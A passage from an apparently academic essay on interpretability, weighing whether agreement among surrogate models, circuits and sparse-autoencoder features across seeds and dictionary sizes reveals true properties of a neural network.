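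A surrogate can have high average fidelity and still fit poorly on the cases it is meant to explain. Eshbaugh fitted a linear surrogate to a network that predicts Californian house prices. Its R² against the network was about 0.65 for the middle 80% of incomes and for the top 10%, but only 0.289 for the bottom 10%. If the tolerance were set at an R² of at least 0.6, this surrogate would count as faithful for most homes but not for those in the poorest areas.

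Burger found the same problem in local surrogates, which cover only the area around one input, as LIME's do. The network classified points in a plane, and Burger chose 50 near its decision boundary. For each, Burger fitted a logistic surrogate to 3,000 random variations of the point and tested it on 4,500 other variations. The mismatch is the mean squared difference between the surrogate's probabilities and the network's.

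| Distance from the point being explained | Share of test inputs | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 |
| all distances | 100% | 0.0536 |

The overall mismatch mostly reflects inputs farther from the point, and the mismatch near the point was about twice as large. At the point itself, the surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average. With a tolerance of 0.06, a typical surrogate here would count as faithful over the neighbourhood but fail near the case it was supposed to explain. Fitting the surrogates to the network's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no decisions made almost no difference.

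Burger recommends measuring fidelity at the point, near it and across the neighbourhood. An analyst who wants consensus claims about one applicant could set a separate tolerance for each of these measures. Plotting the pairs of tolerances, near the point and across the neighbourhood, at which the surrogates no longer all share a claim would give a frontier like Masten and Poirier's.

The test inputs may also be impossible. Burger generated variations of census data by adding random noise to five numerical features, which is a common approach. Of these variations, 73% broke a physical constraint, mostly by having negative capital gains or losses. Someone with no gains and no losses has a 50% chance of getting a negative value for each, so about three-quarters of that person's variations are impossible. Preserving the correlations between features did not help. A tolerance applied to these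 variations would mostly measure agreement on impossible inputs.

Even on realistic inputs, fidelity can fail to separate surrogates that give different explanations. Burger explained 250 predictions of a random forest with local surrogates and varied how the fitting inputs were sampled. Shuffling all the features changed which one had the largest weight in 20.4% of cases, compared with 8% when Burger only drew a fresh sample. The average mismatch on real people near each case changed only slightly, from 0.00642 to 0.00656. A tolerance fine enough to separate those averages would be a poor basis for judging which surrogate explains the forest better.

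## When agreement comes from the surrogate family and not the network

Surrogates can agree for reasons that have little to do with the network, even when they must match it within a strict tolerance on realistic inputs. The family may contain no faithful model that disagrees, or the analyst may not have found the ones that do. In either case the consensus is spurious, and the claim the surrogates agree on may be false of the network.

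### Agreement built into the family

Suppose a network computes

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + 0.5\,x_1 x_2,$$

where the inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variance one. The last term is an interaction. Raising $x_1$ by one unit adds 1.5 to the output when $x_2$ is 1, but only 0.5 when $x_2$ is −1.

An analyst fits weighted sums to this network. The product $x_1x_2$ is uncorrelated with either input, so the best weighted sum is $x_1 + x_2$. Its mismatch is 0.25 and the variance of the network's output is 2.25, which gives an R² of 0.89. Every weighted sum implies that the effect of $x_1$ doesn't depend on $x_2$, so this is an invariant at any tolerance, but it's false of the network. The same goes for the additive models that Laberge and colleagues fitted to house prices, which can't represent interactions either.

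High fidelity doesn't prevent this error. If the interaction had a coefficient of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the best weighted sum would have an R² of 0.995, but the unanimous claim would still be false.

That kind of agreement is at least easy to spot, because it is true of every member of the family, faithful or not. But the claim that raising $x_1$ always raises the output is false for every weighted sum with a negative weight on $x_1$. If the analyst requires an R² of at least 0.85, the weight on $x_1$ lies between 0.70 and 1.30 in every faithful surrogate, so the claim is an invariant. It would remain one until the required R² fell to 0.44. Yet when $x_2$ is below −2, which happens for about 2.3% of inputs, raising $x_1$ lowers the network's output. The faithful surrogates all miss this because a weighted sum gives $x_1$ the same effect everywhere, and in the faithful ones that effect is close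 to the network's average.

### Trees and linear directions

Decision trees have their own limitations. In *Falling Trees*, Babbar, Boner and colleagues (2026) study trees in which each split tests a single feature, for example whether age is above 70. These trees are called axis-aligned because every split is parallel to one of the axes.

A hypothetical lending network approves anyone whose income exceeds their debt, and applicants' incomes and debts are spread evenly and independently over the same range. A tree with three levels of questions can match the network on about 94% of applicants by dividing income into four bands and setting a debt limit for each. In every such tree, a small raise changes the decision only if it moves the applicant's income past one of at most seven cut-offs. In the network, a small raise can change the decision at any income if the applicant's debt is just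 above that income.

Preparing the data can have the same effect. Babbar and colleagues' algorithm works on yes-or-no features, so someone has to convert ages into questions first. If "above 70" is the only question about age, every tree will treat patients aged 71 and 95 alike.

Their trees also have to "fall", meaning that along any path, groups that split off earlier must have a higher risk than groups that split off later. This helps clinicians identify high-risk patients with few questions. But if someone fitted these trees to a network and found that they all put high-risk groups near the top, the agreement would come from a rule the researchers imposed.

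Sparse autoencoders raise a similar problem inside the network. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) notes that these autoencoders presuppose linear representations, in which each feature is a direction and an activation is roughly a sum of features at various strengths. Suppose a network instead represents the twelve months as points on a circle. One autoencoder might have features for winter and summer, while another might have features for spring and autumn. Both would imply that the network has several separate features, and neither could represent the circle as a single feature.

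Paulo and Belrose suggest that if such features exist, autoencoders with different random initializations might make them linear in different ways. Disagreement about the directions could then be a sign that the whole family is wrong, and an analyst who looks only at points of agreement would miss it.

### When an invariant must be true of the network

If some surrogate $g^*$ in the family matches the network exactly, then $M(g^*) = 0$ and $g^*$ is in the Rashomon set at every tolerance, so whatever is true of every member is true of $g^*$. Since $g^*$ gives the same outputs as the network on the inputs used to measure faithfulness, any invariant about those outputs is true of the network too. An invariant about structure, such as "the tree tests income first", is true of $g^*$ but needn't describe how the network computes its outputs, unless the measure of faithfulness also covers the network's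 internals.

This argument fails if no surrogate in the family matches the network exactly. The network is then not one of the models whose agreement the analyst is checking, so a property they all share is not guaranteed to hold for the network.

For this reason, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the residual risk, which is the lowest mismatch any member of the family achieves. A high value means no admissible explanation is adequate. The paper suggests settling arguments about linear representations by estimating the residual risk of linear features. Reporting it is sensible, but a low value doesn't restore the guarantee, as the interaction with a coefficient of 0.1 shows.

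Claims about averages are safer. If a surrogate has mismatch $M$, its average output over a group that makes up a share $p$ of the inputs differs from the network's by at most $\sqrt{M/p}$. For a mismatch of 0.01 and a group that makes up a quarter of the inputs, the bound is 0.2. But this bound comes from the fidelity of one surrogate, so finding a hundred others that agree with it doesn't tighten the bound.

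An exact member of the family also doesn't help if the analyst never checks it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of autoencoder, each with room for exactly 3,200 directions. When all the directions were equally common, three types explained roughly 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions; one found only 3. The fourth type, TopK, which strictly limits how many features can be active, recovered 99.9% of them.

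With more realistic frequencies, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. Every type could have represented the true directions, but training mostly didn't find them. An analyst who had tried only the three types other than TopK would have seen them largely miss the same rare features.

### How easily a sample misses the dissenters

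Most analysts can't check a whole Rashomon set, so they fit a few surrogates and see whether those agree. If 5% of the faithful surrogates contradict a claim, the chance that five independent random draws include none of them is $0.95^5$, or 77%. Getting that chance below 5% takes 59 draws.

| Share that contradicts the claim | Chance that five draws all support it | Draws needed to bring that chance below 5% |
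|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 2,995 |

These figures are for a single claim. If an analyst compares all 190 pairs of 20 inputs, and 5% of the surrogates disagree with the rest on each pair, all 59 sampled surrogates will still agree on about nine pairs.

Even this is optimistic, because training runs aren't uniform draws from the Rashomon set. A fitting procedure reaches some solutions more often than others, and runs that start from similar settings tend to end in similar places. If dissenting models make up 5% of the set but only one training run in 200 produces one, the analyst needs 598 runs instead of 59 for a 95% chance of finding one. A few runs that all agree aren't enough to estimate how often training produces a dissenting model.

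Poiret and colleagues show how small these samples can be in practice. They note that computing a Rashomon set is NP-hard and requires sampling. For each data set, they looked for consensus among the three best-performing models and an ensemble of those three. Three models drawn at random would include none from a 5% minority 86% of the time, and the ensemble is hardly independent of the models it combines. Their finding that explanations converge as the data grow may well be right, but it concerns the models they selected rather than the whole set.

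### Checking every member

Worst-case optimisation, such as Laberge and colleagues' formula for additive models, avoids the sampling problem. Another approach, for small decision trees, is to list every tree that is good enough.

Babbar and colleagues' algorithm, GRAVITree, does this for falling trees up to a chosen depth. It considers each possible first question, then each possible question for the two resulting groups, and so on. At every point it tracks how much loss the rest of the tree can add before the whole tree exceeds the tolerance. If even the best completion of a branch would add more than that, the algorithm discards the branch without listing its trees. It also discards splits that are certain to break the falling rule. Earlier work applied similar methods to ordinary sparse trees, but previous methods for falling rule lists relied on sampling and couldn't guarantee that they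 had found the best list.

With a complete list of good trees, an analyst can show that every good tree tests income, but only under the algorithm's definition of "good". GRAVITree's loss is the share of wrong classifications plus a penalty $\mu$ for each node whose two children both split further. A tree without such nodes is a simple list of rules.

Suppose someone fits these trees to a network's decisions with $\mu = 0.01$. The best tree is a rule list that is wrong on 5% of cases, so its loss is 0.05, and the tolerance allows a loss up to 10% higher, or 0.055. A tree with one penalised node that is wrong on only 4.6% of cases has a loss of 0.046 + 0.01 = 0.056, so the algorithm leaves it out. The analyst could then find that every tree in the set is a rule list, although a more faithful tree that isn't one exists. An exhaustive search finds every tree that meets the tolerance, but it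 can't find a conflicting model that the family or the penalty has excluded.

### Autoencoders that shared a random seed

Nobody can list all the faithful sparse autoencoders for a language model, so researchers compare the ones that exist. Balagansky and colleagues used Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 models. They matched features between autoencoders trained on neighbouring layers and reported positive results. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in the collection had started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose had found that changing the seed alone changes many of the features, so they concluded that the alignment probably depends on the shared seed.

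Korznikov and colleagues' experiments suggest how a shared seed could have this effect. Feature directions tended to stay near their random starting points during training. The team then trained autoencoders whose directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. These autoencoders explained only about 6% less of the variance than unrestricted ones.

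Suppose two autoencoders start from the same direction and each ends at a similarity of 0.8 to it. If what they learned is completely unrelated, their final directions will still have a similarity of about $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. Two unrelated directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the size of the activations in the smaller Gemma model that Korznikov and colleagues used, typically have a similarity of around 0.02. A researcher who used 0.02 as the baseline would see strong agreement that came entirely from the shared seed. Retraining some of the Gemma Scope autoencoders with new seeds would show how much of the reported alignment remains.

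### Repeating the analysis on a randomised network

A more general control is to run the same analysis on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a statistical test. The analyst chooses a score for the explanation, calculates it for the trained network, and repeats the whole procedure on $B$ copies with random weights. If $k$ of the copies score at least as high, the p-value is

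$$p = \frac{1+k}{B+1}.$$

Twenty copies are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05.

The paper tries this on probes trained on a network's activations, with 100 random copies each time. In BERT, an older language model, probes at every layer predicted the sentiment of film reviews far better than guessing, but they weren't significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, only probes at the middle layers did better than those on the random copies.

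The third test measured how well probes on a small language model, Pythia-160M, could predict the coordinates of places from their names. This time the random copies kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the randomised layers. The trained network's final layers did clearly better, so training had added something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

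Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar control on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model described what activates each feature, and they scored the description by how well a model could use it to recognise correctly marked examples. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

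Trained and random networks got similar scores across many settings. One feature in a network with random weights responded to the word "vegetables", and its description scored 0.960. Of 16 example features from a model before training, half scored above 0.85, and the highest scored 0.971. The scores dropped to near chance when Heap and colleagues fed a trained network fresh noise in place of each token's embedding.

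A random network can produce such features because it still receives text, and the same token always enters as the same vector. If an input is a sparse combination of directions, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by random weights $W$ gives $(WD)z$, a combination of new directions with the same sparse strengths $z$. So even if ten autoencoders all found a "vegetables" feature in a trained network, their agreement wouldn't show that training put it there.

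Heap and colleagues did find a measure that distinguished trained networks from random ones. Features in random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. Their result therefore counts against the usual scores, but they don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained networks.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the surrogate instead of the network by freezing parts of the autoencoder at random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of targeted edits to the network, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. Scores this close can't show that the learned parts of an autoencoder have captured the network's own features.

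The analyst could use the randomised test to check whether surrogates of random networks would also share a claim. Weighted sums fitted to any random network all imply that inputs don't interact, so $k = B$ and the p-value is 1. But a true claim can fail the test if it is also true of the random networks, as with the information about places in the embeddings. And the false claim that raising $x_1$ always raises the output could easily pass, since random networks would often give $x_1$ a negative effect. That error comes from the surrogate family, so the analyst needs a different family to find it.

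### Several families, and a deliberate search for a dissenter

Adding a second family can only remove invariants, so claims that survive are at least not specific to one kind of model. But the new family helps only if some of its members are faithful enough to count. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* started with 85 models from six families, including linear models, kernel models and neural networks. Only boosted ensembles qualified on California house prices, and the 27 models that qualified on a wine-quality data set were all boosted ensembles or tree ensembles such as random forests. Agreement among these models is weak evidence about what a neural network would share with them.

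The wine models also show that the explanation method can produce agreement. LIME's local surrogates ranked the same feature first for all 27 models on essentially every wine, while Shapley values gave different top features for 12% of model pairs. At one point the paper takes LIME's agreement to mean that the models reflect the features' true importance. Later it leaves open whether one feature really dominates or LIME makes different models look alike, an effect it calls "explainer homogenization".

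The second possibility is worth taking seriously, since the models were the same and only the method changed. But the differences between the Shapley values may not be real either. When the top feature by Shapley value differed between two wine models, the expected difference in sensitivity was absent 66% of the time. Both methods did better than random attributions. The correlation between the ranking of features and how much the prediction moved when each feature changed was 0.31 for LIME, 0.29 for Shapley values and about zero for random attributions. A more direct way to find out whether the 27 models share a top feature would be to change every feature in each model and record which one moved the prediction most.

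Analysts can also search directly for a counterexample, which often takes less work than drawing 59 surrogates at random. To test the claim that every faithful tree uses income, the analyst fits the best tree with income removed from the inputs. If that tree is within the tolerance, the claim is false. If it isn't, and the algorithm is guaranteed to find the best tree, the claim holds for the whole family.

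The dissenter can come from outside the family as well. Adding a product term to the weighted sums in the first example gives a surrogate that matches the network exactly and contradicts the claim that the inputs don't interact. The analyst can even skip the fitting and query the network four times. For any additive model,

$$g(1,1) - g(1,0) - g(0,1) + g(0,0) = 0,$$

whereas the network gives $2.5 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 0.5$.

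## What circuits and learned features have been found to share

Researchers study how a network computes its outputs by fitting surrogates, mostly circuits and sparse autoencoders, to its internals. Several teams have now compared many surrogates for a single network. Their results give some idea of how much an analyst could conclude from only what the surrogates share.

### Every explanation of one small network

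Méloux and colleagues used a network small enough to check every circuit in it. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits gave the right answer every time.

A circuit shows where a computation happens, but not what the computation is. For each of the 85 circuits, Méloux and colleagues looked for interpretations of the neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fit the neurons' activations at every step. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

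They also worked in the reverse order, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. An alignment of values to neurons is perfect if replacing an intermediate value always has the same effect on the network's output as on the algorithm's. They found 159 perfect alignments, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had far more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit reading counts are too low because the search skipped circuits that kept more than about 70% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers. Méloux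 and colleagues had expected this because a network with more to do should have less spare capacity. The decline stopped being significant after four gates.

The circuits of a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s could not all be enumerated, but its last few layers alone had 3,209 valid ones. If the first part of the network has any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

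The consensus rule depends on what the explanations share, but the main results are counts, which don't show which neurons appear in all 85 circuits. The task alone requires every perfect circuit to use both inputs. It also requires at least two neurons in one of the hidden layers, assuming the usual activation functions, which never fall as their input rises. With one neuron per layer, the output could only rise or only fall as a single weighted sum of the inputs increased, and no such function computes XOR. But these requirements apply to every network of this kind that computes XOR, so they don't explain how this one does it. Intersecting the 85 circuits would be an easy way to find out whether they share anything more.

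### Eleven connections in twenty circuits

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, intersected the circuits they found in the language model GPT-2. Each circuit is a set of connections between the model's components, and Chen and colleagues set all connections outside it to zero. The task was indirect object identification. In a typical sentence, John and Mary go to a shop, John hands a drink to someone, and the model has to supply the last word, "Mary". A circuit passes a test sentence if it makes the right name more probable than the other one.

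One search method penalises connections that earlier circuits already used. It found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that were right on every sentence and shared only 96 connections. In a run of 20 searches, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy. Together they used 7,382 connections, of which 11 appeared in all 20 circuits.

Chen and colleagues call this shared structure negligible and argue that the task has no privileged mechanism. But the circuits do seem to share a core, though a small one. Each circuit used about 2.9% of the model's roughly 32,500 connections. If those connections had been chosen at random, the chance of even one appearing in all 20 circuits would be less than one in $10^{26}$. Random selection is a weak baseline, because a working circuit has to carry information from the input to the output. But the 11 shared connections also scored over 90% on the task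 by themselves, so an analyst who kept only what the 20 circuits share would have a very small explanation that mostly works.

Three of the 11 connections form a chain from the input to the output, through one early component and one attention head, and this chain alone scored 86.7%. But not every faithful circuit uses all three. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so the full model without that connection is itself a faithful circuit, though a huge one. The three connections can therefore be shared by all faithful circuits only if the family is restricted to small circuits.

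Weaker claims hold up better. Removing any two of the three connections cut the full model's accuracy to about 31%, so the model needs at least two of them. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three from the search, they found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy. A consensus claim ought to withstand this kind of deliberate search for a counterexample.

They did find accurate circuits without the three connections after splitting the sentences by the order in which the names appear, and they conclude that even this core is dispensable. In each half, though, the answer is always the name in the same position, so these circuits may be solving an easier task. A circuit could succeed by copying the name in that position, without working out who gave the drink to whom.

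Circuits also had more in common when they had to match the model more closely, as can happen with a tighter tolerance. Chen and colleagues used a method called Edge Pruning to find circuits from different random seeds. When the circuits only had to produce the right name, they shared 35 of the 644 connections that any of them used. They shared 226 of 787 when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

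### When the shared part is not enough to do the task

The components that all circuits share need not form a working circuit. In the earlier network with two sufficient pathways, the A-only and B-only circuits both reproduce the output but share no internal components.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found this problem in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The task was to copy from an earlier sequence. After A B C D, some unrelated words, and then A B C, the model should produce D. They used words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and a mixture of all four. For each of these five conditions, they extracted three circuits per model, 75 in total.

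In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average only 37% of the connections that either used. But two circuits from the same band shared only 39%, so most of the variation came from the extraction procedure rather than the words.

Connections found in all five conditions made up 65.5% of all connections in the smallest model and 15.4% in the largest. Alone, they recovered between 13.7% and 71.4% of the full circuits' accuracy, with the lowest figure in the largest model. Adding the connections shared by most conditions raised this to at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. Requiring unanimity therefore gave true statements about individual connections, but a good circuit also needed the connections found in most conditions. The majority circuit can be trusted here because Bayat Makou and colleagues ran it and measured its accuracy.

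They argue that the circuits differ in structure but carry out the same computation. As evidence, they report that connections found in only one band kept 81% to 97% of their benefit on the other bands, and that the connections of the known copying mechanism were 85% to 100% universal. In this mechanism, some attention heads look at the preceding word, and others use that information to find an earlier match and copy what followed it. The team also swapped internal activations between bands and found them interchangeable. To check their methods, they trained small models to follow two rules that used different components, and the same tests detected the difference.

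The circuits weren't perfect substitutes, however. In the largest model, circuits extracted from rarer words scored 92.1% on more common ones, but circuits extracted from more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to the rare-word circuits being larger. They may well be right, but an analyst with only a common-word circuit would still be missing something the model needs for rare words.

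Circuits can appear to agree when the analyst describes them too loosely. Many studies list the components in a circuit, then keep all of those components' outgoing connections when they test it. Keeping them all raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Two circuits tested this way can both look complete because of connections that neither includes.

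### Testing whether two explanations are equivalent

If structure is a poor guide to whether two explanations agree, it would help to have a test that doesn't depend on it. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose one for deciding whether two models use the same algorithm, even if nobody knows what the algorithm is. It works as follows:

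1. Take each model and alter components outside its circuit. The altered copy should still use the same algorithm.
2. Measure how well a linear transformation can turn one model's internal activations into another's.
3. Check whether each model is closer to its own altered copy than to the other model.
4. Repeat many times. If a model is always closer to its own copy, the score is 0. If its own copy is closer only about half the time, the score is near 1.

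Sun and Toneva first tried this on models whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote four algorithms that sort the list and two that count, and generated 100 models for each. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs of one sorting and one counting model averaged 0.01, so the score also seems to reflect how similar different algorithms are.

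A comparison of GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification gave average scores of 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

This would be a useful way to sort many explanations into a few kinds, but it compares different models and needs a circuit for each one first. With 85 perfect circuits in one network, the analyst would have 85 different views of which components are safe to alter. Someone would need to show that the score is the same whichever circuit the analyst picks.

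### Matching features between sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders present a similar problem, with features in place of connections. A feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it activates, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Two autoencoders can list the same features in a different order, so researchers have to match the features before counting how many the autoencoders share.

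Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They paired the features of two autoencoders one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two runs shared 42% of their features on Pythia 160M, with about 32,000 features per autoencoder, and 30% on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000.

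Adding runs increased the share of matched features only slowly. With nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run still had no match in any of the other eight. Those features could appear again in further runs, since a feature that appears in a tenth of all runs has a 43% chance of being absent from eight others.

The overlap also depends heavily on how the autoencoders are trained. Paulo and Belrose found that it fell with larger dictionaries and with more active features per input, and rose with longer training. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three autoencoders at each of three settings on Pythia-70M. They counted a feature as stable if both other runs had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. About 64% of features were stable with 64 active at a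 time, 56% with 128, and 3% with 256. With 256, most features hardly ever activated, but only about 16% of the rest were stable.

In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) raised the overlap by penalising large weights. Among the features still in use, the share that met Paulo and Belrose's strict standard across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also disabled most of the dictionary. In the runs they examined most closely, the number of usable features fell from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of shared features rose far less than the percentages suggest, from at most about 330 to about 600.

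Their unpenalised autoencoders were trained on the same layer of the same model as Lim and colleagues', but fewer than 10% of their features matched even when compared by decoder direction alone, against 64% for Lim and colleagues. Dictionary size differed, and training length may have too. In Lim and colleagues' runs, 15% of the features they could classify as stable or unstable were stable after 50 million tokens, and 76% after a billion. Readers can therefore learn little about a network from a single overlap figure without the details of the training.

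### How often a feature comes back

Most of these studies compare a handful of runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active at a time. For each feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a similar decoder direction:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{\text{number of other runs with a direction of similarity} \ge 0.7}{95}.$$

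A feature's reappearance probability is the share of runs in which it reappears. It averaged about 0.75, but few features were near the average. About half were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 8% to 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. About 8% were still unstable after training for ten times as long.

An analyst who reported only the stable features would still have around 8,000. These are only candidate invariants, because even a feature found in all 95 other runs could be missing from up to 3% of future runs. Training might also rarely produce the autoencoders that lack it.

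Gerasimov and colleagues switched off randomly chosen stable features and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, because unstable features activate less often. Switching off the unstable features barely affected how well the autoencoder reconstructed GPT-2's activations, and it did little harm to GPT-2's predictions when the researchers fed the reconstruction back into the model. Switching off the stable features did much more damage.

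Stable and unstable features also responded to different things. Automatic descriptions of unstable features mentioned a "substring" 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones, and typical examples were words starting with "Tro" or "wr". Descriptions of stable features were far more likely to mention a "phrase".

Gerasimov and colleagues also repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, a control that interpretability scores had failed. The share of stable features fell sharply, although many features still had convincing descriptions. Agreement between seeds therefore seems to depend on something the network learned.

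It also depends on the kind of autoencoder. The table gives some results for GPT-2. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the autoencoder reproduces.

| Autoencoder | Average active features | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
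| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The most stable type of autoencoder was also the least faithful to the network. The trade-off isn't strict, though, since JumpReLU was more stable than the last TopK autoencoder and equally faithful.

Lim and colleagues found that statistics from a single run can partly predict which features will reappear after retraining. Their classifier used six such statistics and ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one about 87% of the time. The best single predictor was crowding, or how close a feature's direction is to its nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded features were the most stable, although the researchers had expected isolated ones to be.

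### Different features in the same subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues' most interesting claim is that the features that don't recur from run to run still, together, occupy much the same part of the activation space.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one run learns three features that point along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and a second run learns

$$\tfrac13(2,-1,2),\qquad \tfrac13(2,2,-1),\qquad \tfrac13(-1,2,2).$$

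The highest similarity between a feature from the first run and one from the second is 2/3, so no features match at a threshold of 0.7. But both sets span the same space, and either can reconstruct any point in it. The claim that the features span this space therefore holds for both runs, while the claim that there is a feature along the first axis does not.

In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions of one run's unstable features accounted well for those of other runs. They also built artificial data from 80 features in general positions and 20 that lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. The 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the planes found in different runs matched much better than chance.

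This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable features, though Gerasimov and colleagues say it may not explain all of them in real models. The shared subspace is also large. By their measure, the unstable features occupy 59% to 65% of the effective dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500 of 768. A random subspace of 460 dimensions would capture, on average, 60% of the squared length of a random direction. Agreement on such a large subspace is therefore much less informative than agreement on a plane, and it needs to be compared with that random baseline.

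Lim and colleagues considered whether shared subspaces could also explain the stable features. In a crowded region, a feature might have a match within the threshold in another run even if the two represented different things. They therefore checked whether matched features activated on the same tokens. The median correlation was 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best match, so most stable features do seem to be the same across runs. This result does not count against the subspace explanation for the unstable features.

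### Pooling features from many runs

An analyst can build a dictionary from only the features that recur across autoencoders. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the features from several autoencoders, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance probabilities. After brief further training, this pooled dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. Its average interpretability score rose from 0.818 to 0.850, but it did slightly worse on two tests of targeted edits. A dictionary built from the least recurrent features did worse than one trained from scratch for the same short time.

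Gadgil and colleagues had proposed combining autoencoders in 2025. Gerasimov and colleagues describe two versions of the method. Naive bagging trains several autoencoders from different seeds and joins all their features, while the other version uses boosting, where each new model normally learns what the earlier ones missed. Joining everything preserves features found in only one run, which helps someone looking for rare features. The pooled dictionary drops most of these single-run features. It is closer to stability selection than to the consensus rule, because a feature only has to recur often enough to be among the top 16,384.

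The further training also made some of the pooled features less likely to reappear in other runs. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less stable directions help with reconstruction and aren't just noise.

### Features that persist in larger dictionaries

Analysts also have to choose how many features an autoencoder has, and a claim that holds at only one size is hard to attribute to the network. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two models that turn text into vectors. In the autoencoders with 4,096 features, 73% of the directions for one model and 69% for the other had a match in all five larger autoencoders. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For principal components, a standard way of finding directions in data, the overlap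 was at most 15% and usually close to zero.

Peng and colleagues explain this with a theory in which every activation is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a fixed list. Let $p_i$ be how often feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the total frequency of all the features that rank below the $m$ most common. They prove that, under certain conditions, a good enough autoencoder with $m$ features recovers every feature with

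$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $m$. As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ shrinks and rarer features pass the test. Dictionaries of different sizes should therefore agree on the common features and differ on the rare ones, which is what Peng and colleagues found.

The theory would give the consensus rule a firm basis, because the shared features would be the network's own. But the proof assumes that the network represents everything as a sparse sum of directions, as the surrogate family does. The experiments support the theory, but not conclusively, because common features have more influence on training whether or not they are atomic. The experiments also varied the size and the data without isolating the effect of the seed.

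One of their examples shows why a feature missing from some dictionaries may still be real. In a dictionary with 512 features, one feature responded to nearly all words starting with "a". With 2,048, the closest feature responded to only 24% of words starting with "ab" and 34% of those starting with "ap", because separate features responded to those words instead. With 131,072, a feature for nearly all "a" words reappeared. An analyst who required a match at every size would have dropped this feature because of the middle sizes. The gap disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use more features at once, so it came from the settings, not the network.

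### Whether agreement fails or moves to a coarser level

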